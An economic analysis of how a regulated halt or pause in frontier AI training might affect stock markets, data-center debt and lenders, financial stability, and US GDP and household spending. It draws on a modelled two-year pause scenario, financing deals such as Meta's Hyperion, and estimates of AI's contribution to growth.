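The fall was not unusually large for these shares. On July 16 the KOSPI had lost 6.37%, about twice as much, over delays to data-center projects and new Chinese competition in memory chips, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout* (2026). It lost 14.5% in one week of the wider fall that began in October (AP's *AI stocks lead a rebound on Wall Street as European markets drop*).

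The September losses were also brief. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reported that by Thursday chip shares were climbing strongly and analysts were saying that the reasons for investing in AI infrastructure had not changed. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq reaches record high close, AI stocks rally* reported that the Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, closed at a record on September 22. The KOSPI, which was at about 6,910 before the sell-off, closed that day at 7,017.91, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market* (2026).

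Investors reacted even less when a developer stopped. By September 25 OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and on Monday the 28th the Wall Street Journal reported that it was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The S&P 500 fell 0.8% that day, but La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) attributes the fall to bond yields, which had reached their highest level since 2007, and does not mention OpenAI. NVIDIA rose after announcing that it would buy back more of its own shares. The KOSPI lost 2.70%. Jun's *KOSPI falls below 7,000 as chip heavyweights slide after Chuseok* (2026) links that fall to American yields, worries about the AI supply chain and a possible share listing by the memory company Solidigm, and does not mention OpenAI either.

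A pause at one company is weak evidence of how a halt would affect share prices, because the company's rivals can serve its customers and rent its chips. But the calm in share prices suggests that investors saw the pause as temporary, or as a problem for OpenAI alone.

### A model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of a much stricter measure in May 2026. He built it partly out of concern for his own investments, which included a large holding in Micron, and partly to judge how strongly people would oppose a pause.

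In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts data centers above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI of 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their former speed. Cheaper computing power attracts more inference customers, which partly makes up for the drop in training. Other high-performance computing slows by 15% because regulators cannot always tell harmless work from dangerous work. Robotics continues almost as before. After two years, training resumes under moderate regulation, and AI improves at half the speed it would without regulation.

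McCluskey assumes that investors are mostly rational but briefly overreact, partly because some have borrowed to buy shares and must sell when prices fall. He also assumes that prices before the pause are not a bubble. With his middle assumptions, the S&P 500 falls 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later. The table gives the losses he estimates by sector.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
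|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | $4.50 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers, including Oracle | $22 trillion | $7.51 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | $2.07 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.74 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | $4.20 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20.02 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

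The five sector losses add up to the total of $20.02 trillion, which is 27.8% of $72 trillion. About four-fifths of the loss falls on the AI sectors. The rest of the index loses $4.20 trillion at first and recovers nearly all of it within a year, so that part of the fall mostly reflects panic.

McCluskey's results only partly match the share price moves on September 14. If a pause would cut chip shares by 56%, a 5.9% fall corresponds to a rise of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a pause. The same rise should have lowered hyperscalers' share prices by about 3.6%, yet Alphabet and Meta apparently gained. Investors may have had in mind a slowdown that would save those companies money, whereas McCluskey's pause would remove years of growth that their share prices would already reflect when it began.

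### Why later regulation matters more than the length of the pause

McCluskey also changed his assumptions one at a time. The next table shows how far the S&P 500 falls at once under each.

| Assumption | Smallest fall | Middle case | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| How much AI's near-term value depends on new training runs | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
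| How fast computing power could grow | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| How many easy uses for AI remain | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

When he varied the first two together, the fall ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%.

Extending the pause from one year to two adds only 0.3 percentage points to the fall in share prices, and extending it to four adds another 1.8. The fall differs by 5.8 points depending on whether investors expect regulation after the pause to slow AI progress to 75% or 30% of its unregulated speed.

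His revenue forecasts help to explain this. AI revenue shrinks by 2% in the first year of the pause but grows by 33.4% in the second, presumably because customers find more uses for the models they already have. In 2030, when training is legal again but regulated, it grows by 37.7%, and growth then declines gradually to 26% in 2040. After the first year, revenue grows about as fast under the pause as under regulation, so adding another year to the pause changes little.

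Regulation, by contrast, affects every later year. At the end of the pause, AI revenue is $1.22 trillion a year, half of the $2.43 trillion it would have reached without the pause. By 2040 it is $26 trillion, about an eighth of the $201 trillion it would otherwise have reached. The pause halves revenue once, and slower growth afterwards halves it roughly twice more.

This holds only for pauses of up to four years with training allowed afterwards. The limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could last for decades, well outside the range he tested.

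### The assumption of 30% growth

McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040. The world economy has lately grown by around 3% a year. At 30%, output would double in less than three years. He forecasts $201 trillion of AI revenue in 2040, which is more than the world produces in a year today.

McCluskey presents the 30% as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028, not as his own forecast, and expects them to be surprised in 2027 by how powerful AI is. He may be right, but investors did not seem to hold such beliefs in September 2026. The S&P 500 traded at just under 19 times its companies' expected yearly earnings, its lowest valuation since 2023, according to The Straits Times, and ten-year government bonds yielded about 4.94%. McCluskey expects interest rates of about 11% in 2029 if AI grows without regulation, and 7% with a pause.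 If share prices do not yet include explosive growth, a halt now should cause a smaller fall than the same halt in his 2028 scenario.

The assumption matters because the largest losses come late in the forecast. In his forecast, the pause and later regulation reduce revenue through 2040 by an undiscounted total of about $543 trillion. The two years of the pause account for only 0.3% of that total, and the last three years of the forecast account for 70%. None of his tables varies the growth rate directly.

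The model's output includes an "implied" loss of $839.51 trillion in the AI sector's market value. This is clearly wrong as a measure of shareholders' losses, since the whole S&P 500 is worth $72 trillion in the model. The figure is 7.5 times the present value of the lost AI revenue, which the model puts at $111.93 trillion. The program may have multiplied 13 years of sales by a price-to-sales ratio meant for one year. The sector losses are far smaller, so they must come from a different step, but the error is a reason to use the model to explore assumptions and not as a forecast.

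### Most of the fall is a forgone benefit

In theory, a company's market value is the sum of its expected future profits, each discounted for the time until it arrives:

value = profit in year 1 / (1 + i) + profit in year 2 / (1 + i)² + …

Here i is the yearly return that investors require. Some of those profits will come from what the company already has and some from things it has yet to build, and a halt affects the two very differently.

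Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from its existing products, and investors require a return of 8%. If those earnings continued forever without growing, they would be worth $125 billion. The company's shares are worth $300 billion, and the extra $175 billion reflects the growth investors expect from better models. A halt then ends that growth and lowers existing earnings by a tenth, to $9 billion a year. The shares fall to $112.5 billion, a loss of $187.5 billion. Of that loss, $12.5 billion is a direct cost, and the other $175 billion is a forgone benefit, the value investors had placed on profits from future AI.

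Adding the fall in share prices to the value of lost AI progress would count the $175 billion twice. The mistake is easy to make with McCluskey's output, which lists $111.93 trillion of lost AI revenue and a $20.02 trillion fall in the S&P 500 a few lines apart. Adding them to get $132 trillion would be wrong, since the AI companies' shares fall largely because investors no longer expect the profit on that revenue.

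As a rough upper limit, 46% of his fall could be direct. This is a share of the loss after one year, $12.69 trillion, when the panic has passed. By the estimate in the previous section, the four largest buyers would own about $1.9 trillion of equipment and buildings at the end of 2027. If the pause destroyed all of it, and if the chipmakers' entire loss of $3.96 trillion came from profits they earn today, the direct part would be $5.86 trillion. Both assumptions are far too pessimistic, since most chips would keep working and much of a chipmaker's value also rests on growth. The true share is probably much lower, though other companies own equipment too, and nobody can say exactly which of NVIDIA's expected profits count as existing ones.

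The fall in a company's share price already reflects the lost value of its equipment. If Microsoft's data centers lose $50 billion in value, adding that loss to the fall in Microsoft's market value would count it twice. Losses to lenders can be added, because shareholders own only what is left after a company has paid its debts.

Although most of the fall is a forgone benefit, it still makes people poorer. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds NVIDIA shares, for example, may spend less. But listing the fall alongside written-off chips and lost jobs would wrongly treat it as a separate loss of the same kind.

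### Would investors move their money elsewhere?

Supporters of a halt can reply that the money would not disappear, because investors would sell AI shares and buy others. Some evidence supports this. Most shares in the S&P 500 rose on September 14, and nearly seven in ten rose on November 2, during the wider fall in AI shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026).

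Investors could not avoid these losses by moving their money to other industries, because they would have to find buyers for their AI shares at the new, lower price. If $100 of NVIDIA shares falls to $44 overnight, as in McCluskey's model, the owner has $44 to invest in a railroad or a drug company and has lost the other $56.

The reply better describes what happens next. Money that would have paid for new data centers can finance other things, and weaker demand for loans lowers interest rates for all borrowers. Some of the profits investors expected from AI would have come at the expense of existing companies, which is one reason software shares could rise while chip shares fell. In McCluskey's model, companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year, but the whole index is still down 17.6% because no other industry has replaced the growth investors had expected from AI.

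## Who financed the build-out, and could their losses cause a financial crisis?

Whether a halt could cause a financial crisis depends on how much of the AI build-out was financed with loans, and on who made them. Financial crises tend to involve debt, and bank debt in particular, because a borrower who cannot repay passes the loss to a lender, who may have borrowed the money from someone else. Shareholders become poorer when their shares fall, but the fall doesn't leave them owing anyone money. Asia Times (2025) contrasts such crises with the crash of 2000, when investors took losses on shares and bonds and were left a bit poorer.

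### From cash to debt

For years the hyperscalers paid for data centers mostly out of their own income. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), reports that capital spending took about half of the five biggest spenders' cash in 2024 and 95% of it over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

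Much of the borrowing is in ordinary bonds. Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025 (Marcus, *Some disconcerting facts about AI and banking that may have profound consequences*). The whole company is liable for repaying an ordinary bond, so the lender can also rely on income from advertising, shopping or office software, which a halt would barely reduce.

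Hyperscalers also keep some of the debt off their own balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation of the world's central banks), describes the usual method. A separate company acquires or builds the data center. Outside investors provide some of the company's capital, and it borrows the rest by selling debt privately to large investors. The hyperscaler then rents the data center. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of hyperscalers' lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

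Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, supplies much of this money. Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers would need to invest $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028 and that outsiders would fund more than half of it. It expected about $800 billion to come from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, in which a bank packages many loans or leases and sells investors shares in the payments.

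Loans secured on the chips are the newest form of financing. They resemble the loans that airlines use to buy aircraft, but aircraft keep their value much longer than chips do.

So far, hyperscalers have mostly bought the computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders have financed buildings and power connections, often covering 70% to 80% of the cost. In a 200-megawatt campus that costs $8.2 billion, the building and power account for about $2.6 billion. If lenders provide 75% of that, their loans come to about $2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The buildings and power connections that secure these loans also outlast the chips, but a building designed for AI needs an AI tenant, and the loan may run for 20 years.

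### One deal: Meta's Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana will have a capacity of about two gigawatts and cost around $30 billion. In an earlier draft of his study, Van Nieuwerburgh described how Meta financed it.

1. Meta first owned the whole project. It then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
2. In October 2025 the resulting joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion by issuing bonds that mature in 2049. Standard & Poor's rated them A+, one notch below Meta itself. Blue Owl and the bond manager PIMCO led the financing, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026).
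3. Meta agreed to be the only tenant, under five successive four-year leases that start in 2029. Its rent will pay the bondholders.
4. Whenever a lease ends, Meta may give up part or all of the campus. The venture then offers that part for sale, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts Meta's guarantee at $28 billion.

The bonds pay 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the bonds, the difference adds more than $5 billion in interest, which Meta pays through higher rent. In return, Meta can report little debt. Borrowing was about 90% of Hyperion's value but only 25% on Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025. Under American accounting rules, neither the future leases nor the guarantee appears on that balance sheet yet, although Meta will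 have to honour one or the other.

Suppose a halt leaves Meta with more computing power than it needs, and it gives up the whole campus in 2033. If the guaranteed minimum is $24 billion and the best offer for the campus is $10 billion, Meta owes $14 billion, and the bondholders get their money back. They would lose money only if Meta could not pay or a court excused it from paying. Meta's shareholders would bear most of the loss from the halt.

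A similar project without a guarantee would be much weaker. According to 许's article *史上最大投资潮* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Hyperion's expected income is only about 1.15 times its debt payments. If that income fell by more than 13%, it would no longer cover them. If rents fell by 30%, as in the middle case for a training halt, an unguaranteed project with the same debts would default once its tenant could renegotiate. The tenant might also leave, since hyperscalers with spare capacity can move work from rented buildings into their own.

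### Money that goes around in a circle

Chipmakers and cloud companies have also financed their own customers. In the basic arrangement, company A invests in company B, which uses the money to buy from company A (Ramzanali 2026, *After the AI Crash*). Suppliers have long lent money to customers, but buying shares in them on this scale appears to be new, according to Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group.

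Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's computers. A lender, relying on that promise, finances a new data center, and the cloud company orders chips for it. The chipmaker may also own part of the developer. Everyone's sales rise, but the only money from outside these companies comes from the developer's customers, new investors and the lender.

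A training halt could break all these links at once. The developer would need far less computing power and find it harder to raise money, because it could no longer promise investors a better model. The cloud company would lose a large customer just as its stake in that customer lost value. The chipmaker would lose orders and perhaps the value of a stake. The lender would be left with a data center whose main tenant could not pay. Anthropic's computing contracts alone total about $800 billion.

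Ramzanali argues that because the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, a small problem at one can quickly spread to all. This argument is convincing for share prices but less so for bankruptcies. If Alphabet's stake in Anthropic became worthless, Alphabet would be poorer but would still pay its debts. The dangerous links are loans, such as those to a separate company, described in Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, that owns chips and depends on payments from Anthropic. If Anthropic failed to pay, that company might have to sell the chips to repay its investors. If several developers failed at once, many used chips would be for sale at the same time and would sell for less.

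### Who would default first?

The three kinds of company that use this money would fare very differently in a training halt.

| | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income apart from frontier AI | Large: advertising, shopping, software, ordinary cloud services | Little | Little |
| Main obligations | Bonds, leases and guarantees | Loans and bonds used to buy chips | Long contracts for computing power |
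| Likely effect | Lower profits; some guarantees fall due | Lower rents against fixed interest payments | Contracts for more computing power than they need |
| Who bears most of the loss | Their shareholders | Their shareholders, then lenders | Their investors, then suppliers |

Investors already consider the neoclouds risky. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15% in November 2026, Furman reports, and insurance against its default cost about 12% of the insured amount per year. The price of such insurance gives a rough probability of default:

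yearly probability of default = yearly price of insurance / share of the loan lost in a default

If lenders lose 60% in a default, a price of 12% a year for insurance against default implies a 20% chance of default each year, or about two in three over five years. In late July the price was about 8.55%, and traders put the five-year probability at roughly 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. These figures probably overstate the chance of default, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

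Oracle is the weakest of the hyperscalers by this measure. It has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, and insurance against its default costs about 3% a year, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. The same calculation gives a little under a one in four chance that it defaults within five years. A halt would hit some borrowers that investors already consider at risk of default.

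### What banks, insurers and pension funds hold

According to the Chicago Fed, part of the American central bank, the average bank's outstanding loans to industries close to AI equal about 9% of its tier 1 capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The figure is about 25% when it includes credit that banks have promised but not yet paid out, which companies in trouble often draw on before they default. If borrowers drew all of that credit and banks lost 40% of the total owed, the average bank would lose about a tenth of its tier 1 capital, which would be painful but would not bankrupt it. However, some banks have lent much more than the average. The measure also includes software companies, many of which a halt might help.

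Van Nieuwerburgh himself gave a larger figure in a Brookings podcast that 许 summarises. He said that separate financing companies and similar structures had issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and that banks held about half of it.

Banks also lend to private credit funds, which then lend to data centers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put banks' direct credit lines to private credit at around $220 billion, as Shaping Tomorrow reports, while commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. Private credit totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. These estimates vary widely, and the board says "significant data gaps" make it harder to judge the risks, according to Invezz's *Nvidia, Meta, Tesla are worth trillions, but who funds this AI boom?* (2026).

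Most of the money in private credit comes from pension funds, insurers and university endowments, according to Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts*. Some credit funds have bought insurance companies, whose portfolios they can fill with their own loans. So people with a pension or a life insurance policy could bear some of the losses without knowing they were exposed. But a pension fund pays out over decades, and its members, unlike a bank's depositors, generally cannot all demand their money at once.

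Lenders would also have some gains to set against their losses. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin, reports that business development companies, American funds that lend to smaller firms, have about $115 billion of loans to software companies, roughly a fifth of their lending. A halt might make those loans safer, for the same reason that software shares rose when Amodei called for a slowdown.

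### How far a loss travels

A simplified example shows when a bank would lose money. Suppose a project has $100 of data-center equipment and buildings. Its owners put in $10, and a private credit fund lent the other $90. The fund raised $45 of that from its own investors and borrowed $45 from a bank, about the ratio Furman gives for business development companies. Nobody guarantees the project's debt. The table applies the percentage losses estimated for each kind of halt, assuming buildings and power connections keep a third of their value in a compute shutdown.

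| Kind of halt | Fall in value | Project owners lose | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | $5 | $5 of $10 | $0 of $45 | $0 of $45 |
| Training halt, strong demand for inference | $19 | $10 | $9 | $0 |
| Training halt, middle case | $37 | $10 | $27 | $0 |
| Training halt, weak demand for inference | $72 | $10 | $45 | $17 |
| Compute shutdown | $87 | $10 | $45 | $32 |

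The bank loses money only if the assets lose more than 55% of their value. A training halt would probably cause a smaller fall than that, and a compute shutdown would cause a much larger one. A bank that lent directly to the project would be in the fund's position and start losing money after a 10% fall.

The amounts in each row add up to the fall in value, so a lender's loss on a data center is part of the equipment loss at that data center, not an extra cost.

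### The $2 trillion scenario

Van Nieuwerburgh told the Wall Street Journal that loan losses could reach $2 trillion if borrowing for data centers grows as he expects and the boom then collapses after about two years, according to Sky News Arabia's account of the interview. The figure excludes losses on shares.

In his Brookings study, he estimates that a campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt, and that by 2032 American developers will have completed 183 gigawatts and begun spending on another 118. He puts total spending from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year, which is a larger share than the country spent on canals, railroads or highways at comparable stages. His March draft had put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP. He adds that builders might fall short, for example because they lack power connections or chips.

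At that average pace, developers would spend a little over $5 trillion from 2025 through 2028. If loans covered 40% of this, as in Morgan Stanley's forecast, lenders would have about $2.1 trillion at risk and would have to lose nearly all of it for losses to reach $2 trillion. If loans covered 80%, they would have to lose about half. Spending will probably be below average in the early years, which would make a $2 trillion loss less likely. Loans to suppliers and power companies could add to the losses. For a bust in 2028, $2 trillion looks closer to an upper limit than a likely result.

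A halt now would affect less debt, because only $1.4 trillion has been issued so far. If the assets behind that debt lost 37% of their value, as in the middle case for a training halt, lenders would lose about $420 billion with 90% debt financing, or about $220 billion with 75%. Guarantees like Meta's would shift part of that loss to the hyperscalers. In a compute shutdown, lenders' losses could reach about $1.2 trillion.

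If borrowing grows as Van Nieuwerburgh expects, lenders would lose more from a halt in 2028 than from the same halt in 2026.

### Is it 2008 again?

The BIS has grown more worried during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". By June, the BIS annual report warned that disappointing returns could trigger "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long investment bust, according to Fortune (2026). *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) compared the danger with 2008, pointing to circular deals and poor disclosure of which assets borrowers have pledged as collateral. Ramzanali, who also draws the comparison with 2008, thinks an AI crash could stay within the technology industry, as in 2000, or spread through opaque debt to banks, insurers and the whole economy.

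Furman thinks a repeat of 2008 is unlikely, largely because lenders relied less on borrowed money than firms did before that crisis. Firms that held risky mortgage securities then had borrowed so much that their assets were 30 to 40 times their own capital or more. At 30 times, a fall of just over 3% in the value of those assets wipes out the owners. A business development company with one dollar of debt for each dollar of its own capital can lose half its assets before its lenders lose anything.

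The loans also run much longer than in 2008. Firms then financed long-term mortgages with overnight loans, and lenders could force them to sell everything at once by refusing to renew those loans the next morning. Most of the bonds that hyperscalers issued in 2025 run for more than five years, as BIS notes, and Beignet's creditors cannot demand their $27 billion back just because they have become nervous. Some mismatches remain. PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, reports that the danger of many data-center loans falling due at the same time has receded, but that chips still lose value faster than the leases on them run out.

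The argument that these losses would not cause a financial crisis is weakest on concentration. Data-center lenders depend on a handful of tenants, who depend in turn on a few AI developers, whereas a mortgage fund in 2007 held loans to thousands of households in different cities. A pension fund may think it has spread its risks by owning Microsoft shares, Oracle bonds and a stake in a property fund that rents to both, but a halt could reduce the value of all three.

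Furman is also reassured that everyone is nervous. Investors had believed that the securities that spread the 2008 crisis were completely safe, whereas CoreWeave's lenders charge it a lot for the risk. But CoreWeave is among the weakest borrowers. Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree questioned in December 2025 whether it was prudent to lend to hyperscalers for 30 years, sometimes at only one percentage point more than the American government paid. If investors wrongly believe that some assets in the AI boom are safe, those assets are more likely to be Meta's guarantees than CoreWeave's bonds.

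Still, Meta can pay its guarantees from its large business, whereas the owners of mortgage securities had no comparable backing. The evidence on debt and maturities supports Furman's view in the case of a training halt, which would probably bankrupt some neoclouds and cause heavy losses at private credit funds without bringing down the banking system. It is much less reassuring about a compute shutdown. Van Nieuwerburgh himself wrote in March that it would be "premature" to call the sector a systemic risk, and asked instead under what conditions it could become one.

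### When a law causes the loss

In an ordinary bust, the weakest companies fail first, and stronger ones buy their equipment. If CoreWeave failed, Microsoft might buy its chips at a discount, and CoreWeave's lenders would recover part of their money. A halt would hit every borrower on the same day, including the companies that would otherwise buy the equipment. Used chips would sell for less, and lenders would recover less from each default than they did in past bankruptcies. After a compute shutdown, there might be no legal buyers.

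Who bears the losses from a halt would depend partly on contracts. Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as an act of government, prevents it from performing. Others have a change-in-law clause that sets who pays when new rules raise costs, and some leases require rent whatever happens. These terms matter for financial stability because a company like Meta could absorb the loss, while a fund that had borrowed from a bank might not.

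A tenant would find it hard to use such a clause after a training halt. It could still legally occupy the building and run the chips for inference, so the halt would have made the lease unprofitable but not impossible to perform. After a compute shutdown, however, the tenant could argue that the government had banned the only use for which it rented the site. Lenders relying on a hyperscaler's promise might then find that it did not cover this case. Years of lawsuits could follow, during which nobody would know what the loans were worth.

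Governments can also announce the date of a legal halt in advance, unlike that of a bust. With a year's notice, lenders could stop financing new sites, ask for more collateral and build up reserves, while developers renegotiated contracts. But bond prices would fall on the announcement, and companies that feared losing access to borrowing would draw on their bank credit lines while they still could. At the average bank, loans to AI-related industries could then rise from 9% of tier 1 capital towards 25% before the halt began.

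## Would a halt cause a recession?

The American banking system would probably survive a training halt, but a country can fall into recession without a banking crisis, as the United States did in 2001 after technology shares collapsed. A recession is a broad decline in output and employment that lasts more than a few months. A halt would reduce demand even if every lender stayed solvent, because companies would build fewer data centers and households whose shares had lost value would spend less.

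### AI's share of American growth

US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $31 trillion. In November 2026 CBS News reported that Federal Reserve researchers had put AI-related spending at roughly 20% of GDP, which would be more than $6 trillion a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion, or 2.5% of GDP.

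The research appears to be *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), which measured how much AI-related investment contributed to GDP growth. If the economy grows by 2%, a fifth of that growth is 0.4% of GDP, while a fifth of GDP itself is 50 times as much.

Estimates of AI's share of growth still vary widely, mostly because they treat imports differently. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center, including $75 on servers from Taiwan. Statisticians record $100 of investment and subtract $75 of imports, so GDP rises by $25. An estimate that leaves out the subtraction would count the full $100, which is four times the data center's actual contribution to GDP.

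The Federal Reserve researchers' figures, as given in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), show how much imports reduce AI's contribution to growth. In the first quarter of 2026 the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. AI-related investment contributed 1.18 percentage points of that (more than half) before subtracting imports of computer equipment, and 0.73 points (about a third) after. In the previous quarter companies had bought so much foreign hardware that the contribution fell from 0.75 points to 0.14. Soto and colleagues warn that their categories also cover some investment unrelated to AI, such as power equipment for ordinary factories.

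*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by Knightley at the Dutch bank ING, compares several definitions for the same period. The broadest includes photocopiers and medical instruments, which official statistics group with computers.

Some estimates also include spending by people whose shares have risen. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, attributes nearly a quarter of recent growth to AI investment alone and about a third to investment and share gains together, according to Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition*. Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth* also attributes a third of growth to AI. This probably includes both effects, because the firm estimates that investment adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year and share gains about 0.5. JPMorgan's estimate of a fifth comes from a column in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe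 Zaobao, 莫约's *AI引发的经济放缓阴影*.

| Estimate by | Period | What it counts | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightley, broadest definition | Year to mid-2026 | Technology investment, without subtracting imports | 50% |
| Knightley, narrower definition | Year to mid-2026 | Computers and software, without subtracting imports | 44% |
| Knightley, preferred definition | Year to mid-2026 | Computers, software and data centers, less net imports | 36% |
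| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Investment, less net imports of computers | 35% |
| Capital Economics | Year to mid-2026 | Probably investment and share gains | About 33% |
| JPMorgan | A recent year | AI-related investment | About 20% |

The choice of period also makes a difference. Furman calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% without technology investment (Fortune, 2025). By that calculation, technology accounted for 92% of growth, a figure that politicians on both sides repeated, but Furman had not subtracted imports. For the first three quarters of the year, the research firm Pantheon attributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth to AI-related sectors (Fortune, 2026). Goldman Sachs later put the effect of AI investment on 2025 growth at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed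 Wall Street and Washington*.

### If the spending stopped

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so none of these shares gives the cost of a halt. A company that spends $100 billion on data centers every year adds nothing to growth after the first year. If it then stops, GDP falls by the part of the $100 billion that paid for American work. The loss from a halt therefore depends on how much companies are spending when the halt begins.

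If $800 billion of yearly spending stopped, and 75% of it would have bought imports, domestic output would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. The 75% is Furman's estimate. He assumes that about 90% of spending on computers goes abroad, along with 80% of spending on communications equipment and only 10% of spending on construction. He adds that trade data suggest an even higher import share.

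The $800 billion is roughly what the five largest hyperscalers expect to spend worldwide in 2026. Some of it pays for data centers in other countries, and cancelling those would do little to reduce American output. If a fifth of the spending takes place abroad, the direct American loss falls to about $160 billion. Capital Economics estimates, according to CBS News, that a 10% drop in AI spending would take about 0.1% off GDP growth. Scaled up to a complete stop, that is about 1% of GDP. A range of 0.5% to 1% of GDP seems reasonable.

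Beyond the direct loss, a halt would also reduce consumer spending, because electricians who lose work spend less in shops. Lower interest rates have the opposite effect, encouraging people to buy houses and companies to invest. Furman tried to capture both effects with FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff has used since 1996.

He first estimated how much spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, of which imports made up about one percentage point. He then ran the model with and without that excess. In the model, the build-out raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The GDP gain nearly equals the domestic part of the excess spending, so the knock-on effects and the higher interest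 rates roughly cancel out.

Furman's estimate of the excess may be a better measure of what a halt could remove than the full $840 billion, which includes ordinary office computers. A training halt would also let companies keep buying equipment for inference. But the excess is growing, and if it keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, GDP at the end of 2028 will be 0.7% higher than without the build-out, more than twice today's effect.

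### When households feel poorer

The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. Economists express it in cents of extra spending per dollar of extra wealth. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper that put the American average at 3.5 cents between 1990 and 2005 and at 2.6 cents in the years to 2020. The average has fallen because more of the wealth belongs to richer people, who spend less of any gain. The top fifth of households by income spends 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, and the rest spend about 7.5 cents. Knightley assumes an average of 1.5 cents today.

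*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a figure of 2 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth. Capital Economics seems to assume about the same. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, told CBS News that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn a 0.5% boost to growth into a 0.5% drag. American households owned about $40 trillion of shares in early 2026, so a 20% fall would cost them about $8 trillion. A drag of 0.5% of GDP is a little under 2 cents per dollar lost.

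In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, described earlier, the S&P 500 loses $20 trillion at once. The middle column of the table is for the case where American households bear all of that loss. The last column is for the case where they lose 28% of their $40 trillion, or about $11 trillion, and foreign owners and institutions bear the rest.

| Cut in spending per dollar lost | Households lose $20 trillion | Households lose $11 trillion |
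|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cents (richest fifth only) | $160 billion (0.5% of GDP) | $90 billion (0.3%) |
| 1.5 cents | $300 billion (1.0%) | $165 billion (0.5%) |
| 2 cents | $400 billion (1.3%) | $220 billion (0.7%) |
| 3.5 cents | $700 billion (2.3%) | $385 billion (1.2%) |

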